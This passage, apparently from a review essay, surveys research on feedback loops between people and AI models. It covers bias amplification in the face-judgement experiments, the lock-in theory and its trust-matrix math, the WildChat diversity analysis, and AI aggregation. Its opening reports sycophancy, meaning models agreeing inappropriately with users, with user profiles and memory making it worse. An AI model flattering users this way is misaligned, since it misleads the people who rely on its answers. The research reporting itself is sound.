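It would also require testing models with the personal information they use in practice. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation containing personal details also raised it, even when the details were about someone else, whereas a long impersonal text slightly reduced it. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence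 that it did so generally. A model that does well on questions from strangers may therefore agree more readily with someone it has stored months of information about.

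## Shared beliefs: when models learn from users and users learn from models

A model can spread a mistaken belief without flattering anyone. If many people share a slight bias, a model trained on their judgements can learn it and pass it on to people who did not have it. Those people's judgements may then become training data for the next model.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that tested part of this loop. In the main task, people saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

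The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points. Most of this bias came from the first block of trials, where they answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time, and it shrank with practice. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets of faces. It answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time, a bias of about 15 points, compared with 3 in the answers it was trained on.

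### Why the model exaggerated the bias

When the researchers trained the network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias (1 point). It exaggerated the bias in people's answers because those answers were also noisy, matching the faces only 63% of the time.

Suppose the training answers are noise, unrelated to the faces, but 53% of them are "more sad". A model that gives each answer as often as people did will match 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of them. A model that always says "more sad" will match 53%, so training favours the second model. Glickman and Sharot ran this test, and the network called every set "more sad". When they instead took the correct answers and switched 3% of them to "more sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 points. A model is therefore most likely to exaggerate a bias on questions that people find hard.

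The network trained on people's answers was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people were. Given its bias, this implies that it judged roughly 81% of the sad sets correctly but only half of the happy ones. Someone who copied it would make slightly fewer mistakes, but most of them would be judging happy sets to be sad.

### What people learned from the model

Fifty new participants first judged 150 sets of faces alone and showed no overall bias (49.9%). For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. The researchers measured bias in the answers people gave before seeing the network's, so simple copying cannot explain the result.

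For comparison, other groups saw answers from people who had learned the task from the first participants' responses. Those people answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first participants did. The researchers also misled two groups about the source of the answers they saw.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Own "more sad" answers, first to last block | Changed answer after a disagreement |
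|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | Another person | No significant rise (average 51.5%) | 11.3% |

The answers people saw and whether those answers were labelled as human or AI both affected how much bias they learned. People learned less bias from the network when they thought it was a person, and human answers biased them only when they thought the answers came from AI. The label had its largest effect on whether they changed an answer after a disagreement.

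In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two effects were equally large relative to how participants had done alone, but they thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

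Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. After seeing some of these pictures, people chose a White man as the likeliest financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

### One pass round the loop

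In the faces experiment, a bias of 3 points among the first participants grew to 11 points among later participants by their last block. The researchers observed only one pass, because they did not train a second network on the later participants' answers. If each further pass multiplied the bias by as much, it would soon reach its maximum. They also did not test how long the bias lasted. If it fades soon after people stop using the model, less of it will reach the next round of training data.

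People can also learn the opposite of a bias they already have. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people to choose character traits that fitted photographs of strangers. Without advice, people tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female ones for women. Their choices became more stereotypical when recommendations presented as coming from an AI system followed these stereotypes, and the pattern reversed when the recommendations contradicted them.

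Stereotypical recommendations influenced people more than the opposite ones did. In the second experiment, people's choices showed 46% of the bias in the stereotypical recommendations but 29% of the bias in the opposite ones. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant when GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions instead of the system highlighting traits. Neutral descriptions removed people's stereotyping in one experiment but not in the next, where GPT-3.5's wording was less constrained.

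This is encouraging for developers who correct a model's bias. But the participants could see the recommendations while choosing, so the experiments don't show whether their own impressions had changed. The researchers also set the direction of the bias, so no model was learning from people.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that repeated feedback between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The cause in their theory is double counting, which requires neither flattery nor an initial bias.

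Suppose Nina measures a bridge, gets 110 metres and tells a chatbot, which learns the figure and later repeats it to her. If she treats the reply as a second measurement, she becomes more confident, although there is still only one. If she then tells the chatbot she is more confident, it may also count her measurement twice.

In the mathematical version, *N* agents (one AI model and *N* − 1 users) estimate an unknown number. In every round, each agent makes a new measurement with random error. The agents also hear others' opinions, but users talk only to the model. A trust matrix records how much weight each agent gives to what another reports. With two users, it is:

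| | Trust in the model | Trust in user 1 | Trust in user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | *λ*<sub>1</sub> | *λ*<sub>1</sub> |
| User 1 | *λ*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | *λ*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 |

A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting ten measurements' worth of confidence as one.

Let *p*(*t*) be the confidence an agent has earned from its own measurements by round *t*, counted in measurements. Let *q<sub>U</sub>* and *q<sub>M</sub>* be the total confidence of each user and of the model once they have added what they heard in the previous round:

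*q<sub>U</sub>*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t* + 1) + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*q<sub>M</sub>*(*t*)

*q<sub>M</sub>*(*t* + 2) = *p*(*t* + 2) + (*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*q<sub>U</sub>*(*t* + 1)

Putting the first line into the second gives

*q<sub>M</sub>*(*t* + 2) = *p*(*t* + 2) + (*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*p*(*t* + 1) + (*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub>*q<sub>M</sub>*(*t*)

The last term is the model's own earlier confidence, returned to it by the users. These echoes fade if (*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub> is below 1, but if it is above 1 they grow exponentially, while the number of real measurements grows only steadily. Each agent's estimate is an average weighted by confidence, so the early measurements, which have echoed the longest, then eventually outweigh all later ones.

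With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 each way, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. Beliefs still reach the truth, though the agents become overconfident on the way. If trust rises to 0.11 each way, the product is 1.21. One unit of the model's confidence then grows to about 13,800 units over 100 rounds, while each user makes only 100 measurements.

Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs reach the truth with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. (They state the theorem for private estimates, which always approach the truth, but the proof concerns the combined beliefs.) They also show the result holds if levels of trust differ and change slowly, as long as the sum of *λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub> over all users stays above 1 by a fixed margin.

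### How wrong would the shared belief be?

The theorem doesn't specify how far from the truth the group will settle, and a belief with any error, however small, counts as false. If 100 people make independent errors, the average of their first measurements is typically off by a tenth as much as one person's measurement. Adding users at a given level of trust makes lock-in more likely, but it also tends to make the locked-in value more accurate.

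This reassurance depends on people making different mistakes. If they all rely on the same misleading news report, averaging will not remove the error. Most of the theory assumes independent errors, but Glickman and Sharot's first participants shared a bias. A population with a shared bias can settle on a wrong answer even below the threshold.

The number of users also matters less if trust in each of them falls as the group grows. If the model averages its users' views, for example, then *λ*<sub>1</sub> = 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is *λ*<sub>2</sub>, regardless of the number of users. Lock-in then requires people to give the model's claims more than their full stated weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall in larger groups, noting that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

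### Do people and developers ignore the double counting?

Nina could avoid double counting by subtracting the part of the chatbot's confidence that came from her, and the developer could avoid it by subtracting the part of her confidence that came from the chatbot, but neither knows how much to subtract. The participants who judged moving dots underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, and someone who doesn't know that a model has shaped her opinion can't warn its developer.

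Still, those experiments don't show people counting their own evidence twice. Participants never helped train the algorithm they worked with, so they were right to treat its answers as independent of their own. Researchers could test for double counting directly by telling some people that a model had learned from their earlier answers and checking whether they trusted it less when it agreed with them.

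Qiu and colleagues say that current training methods treat people's feedback as something the model cannot influence. This fairly describes the usual mathematics, but OpenAI's statement about the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that developers are at least partly aware of the problem. A developer could ask raters for their own answer before showing them the model's, although earlier conversations might already have influenced the raters.

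### Can independent evidence break the loop?

A steady supply of true evidence does not prevent lock-in. The users in the theory measure the unknown number in every round and still lock in, because the echoes grow faster than the evidence. For the same reason, a fact-checker would have little effect if its reports carried only as much weight as a few measurements.

Evidence works much better if it changes whom people trust. In the theory, a user forms a new belief each round from her own measurements and the model's latest report. If she stopped listening to the model, her belief would immediately return to the average of her own measurements, which by then would be close to the truth. Lock-in therefore lasts only as long as people trust the model. Real people might find it harder to escape, because they may not remember which of their beliefs came from their own experience, or may have stopped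 checking for themselves.

She may also see no reason to leave, because the model appears to be based on thousands of measurements, while she has 100. If the shared belief is far from the truth, her measurements will soon make her suspicious. But if it is off by only a tenth of the typical error in one measurement, she would need about 900 to be reasonably sure it was wrong.

Developers can also give a model evidence from outside the loop. For example, whether a program passes its tests does not depend on what users believe about it. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking and capabilities that do not depend on human opinion among the forces against lock-in, but leave open how these interact with the feedback loop. Such evidence is hardest to find for moral and political questions, where it is also harder to say what would count as a false belief.

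### Slower retraining

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a different theory in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* and reach a less pessimistic conclusion. In it, each person starts with one piece of information and then repeatedly averages the opinions of the people they listen to. Some people have more influence than their information deserves, so the group can end up with wrong beliefs even without AI. An AI system can correct this imbalance or make it worse.

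The system's output *a* follows a weighted average of people's opinions, *m*:

*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρa*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*)*m*(*t*)

A high *ρ* means slow updating. People in turn give the system's output a weight of *β* and one another's opinions the rest.

Suppose there are 100 people, and everyone gives half their attention to the same celebrity. Without AI, the celebrity's information determines half of the group's final belief. Now add a system that begins with an equal average of everyone's original opinions, and let *β* be 0.2. The share of the final belief that comes from this first average is

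*β* / (*β* + 1 − *ρ*)

With fast updating (*ρ* = 0.1), this share is 18%, and the celebrity still determines 41% of the final belief. With slow updating (*ρ* = 0.95), the share is 80%, and the celebrity determines only 11%. The slow system preserves what people thought before they influenced one another, while the fast one soon learns the celebrity's opinion from followers who have adopted it.

The system helps at either speed here because its first average happens to weight everyone correctly. A real developer wouldn't know exactly who listens to whom. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if updating is slow enough, some range of training weights improves the group's belief across all the situations the developer considers possible, but no range does if updating is too fast.

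Slow updating has no downside in this theory because nobody learns anything new after the start. In a changing world, a slow system would also preserve outdated beliefs. Acemoglu and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not depend on speed. It uses several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic. They find that replacing these systems with one global system makes the group's belief worse on at least one topic.

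### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues tested whether lock-in could also occur when opinions are expressed as sentences. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people, each with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, and then updated their opinions. They were told that the authority had expertise, but it drew its opinions from the group.

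Diversity fell on all four topics. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. The simulated people began with opinions on both sides, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to one end of the scale. Eight runs gave similar results.

The instructions probably contributed to this, because they required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to say that the issue was complex, which left little room for moderate opinions. The believers and the authority were also copies of one model, so they may have converged on opinions the model already tended to produce. Running the simulation with an authority that could not see the group's opinions would help separate that effect from the feedback loop. The simulated people also received no new evidence, so the simulation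 doesn't show whether they would have resisted it.

### Did new versions of GPT narrow what people talked about?

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat. This dataset contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They removed conversations that seemed automated, extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

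They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be. The score is 1 if concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair held a thousand concepts.

Over the year, diversity on these topics fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that the increase may reflect people discovering more uses for the models. Across all topics, diversity fell for both groups. Diversity was also higher among light users who had had more conversations, but lower among heavy users who had had more.

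The researchers were more interested in what happened when the website switched to a new version of a model. If new versions learn from people whom earlier versions influenced, each switch might speed up the loss of diversity. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three switches they could study. But after the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures showed a significant downturn, and one pointed upwards (*p* = 0.06).

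A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. All six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07).

The argument for a causal effect is that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch probably comes from the new version. This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide, because something else may have changed at about the same time and there were only three switches. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why diversity fell.

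Even if the new versions caused the fall, they may have done so through something other than the feedback loop. A new version might be better at programming, for example, and attract more questions about code. Restricting the analysis to moral, political and religious concepts reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a new version may also handle those subjects differently.

The measure also records what people talk about, not what they believe. Two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate may look alike because they mention the same concepts, while a group that agreed about everything could look diverse because it discussed many subjects. To detect shared beliefs, researchers would need to measure the positions people take.

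AI companies could run a stronger test by giving the new version to a random half of users and leaving the rest with the old one. This would show whether the new version changed people's opinions. To find out whether the feedback loop was responsible, a company would also need to train two versions that differ only in whether they learned from its users' recent feedback, and assign people to them at random.
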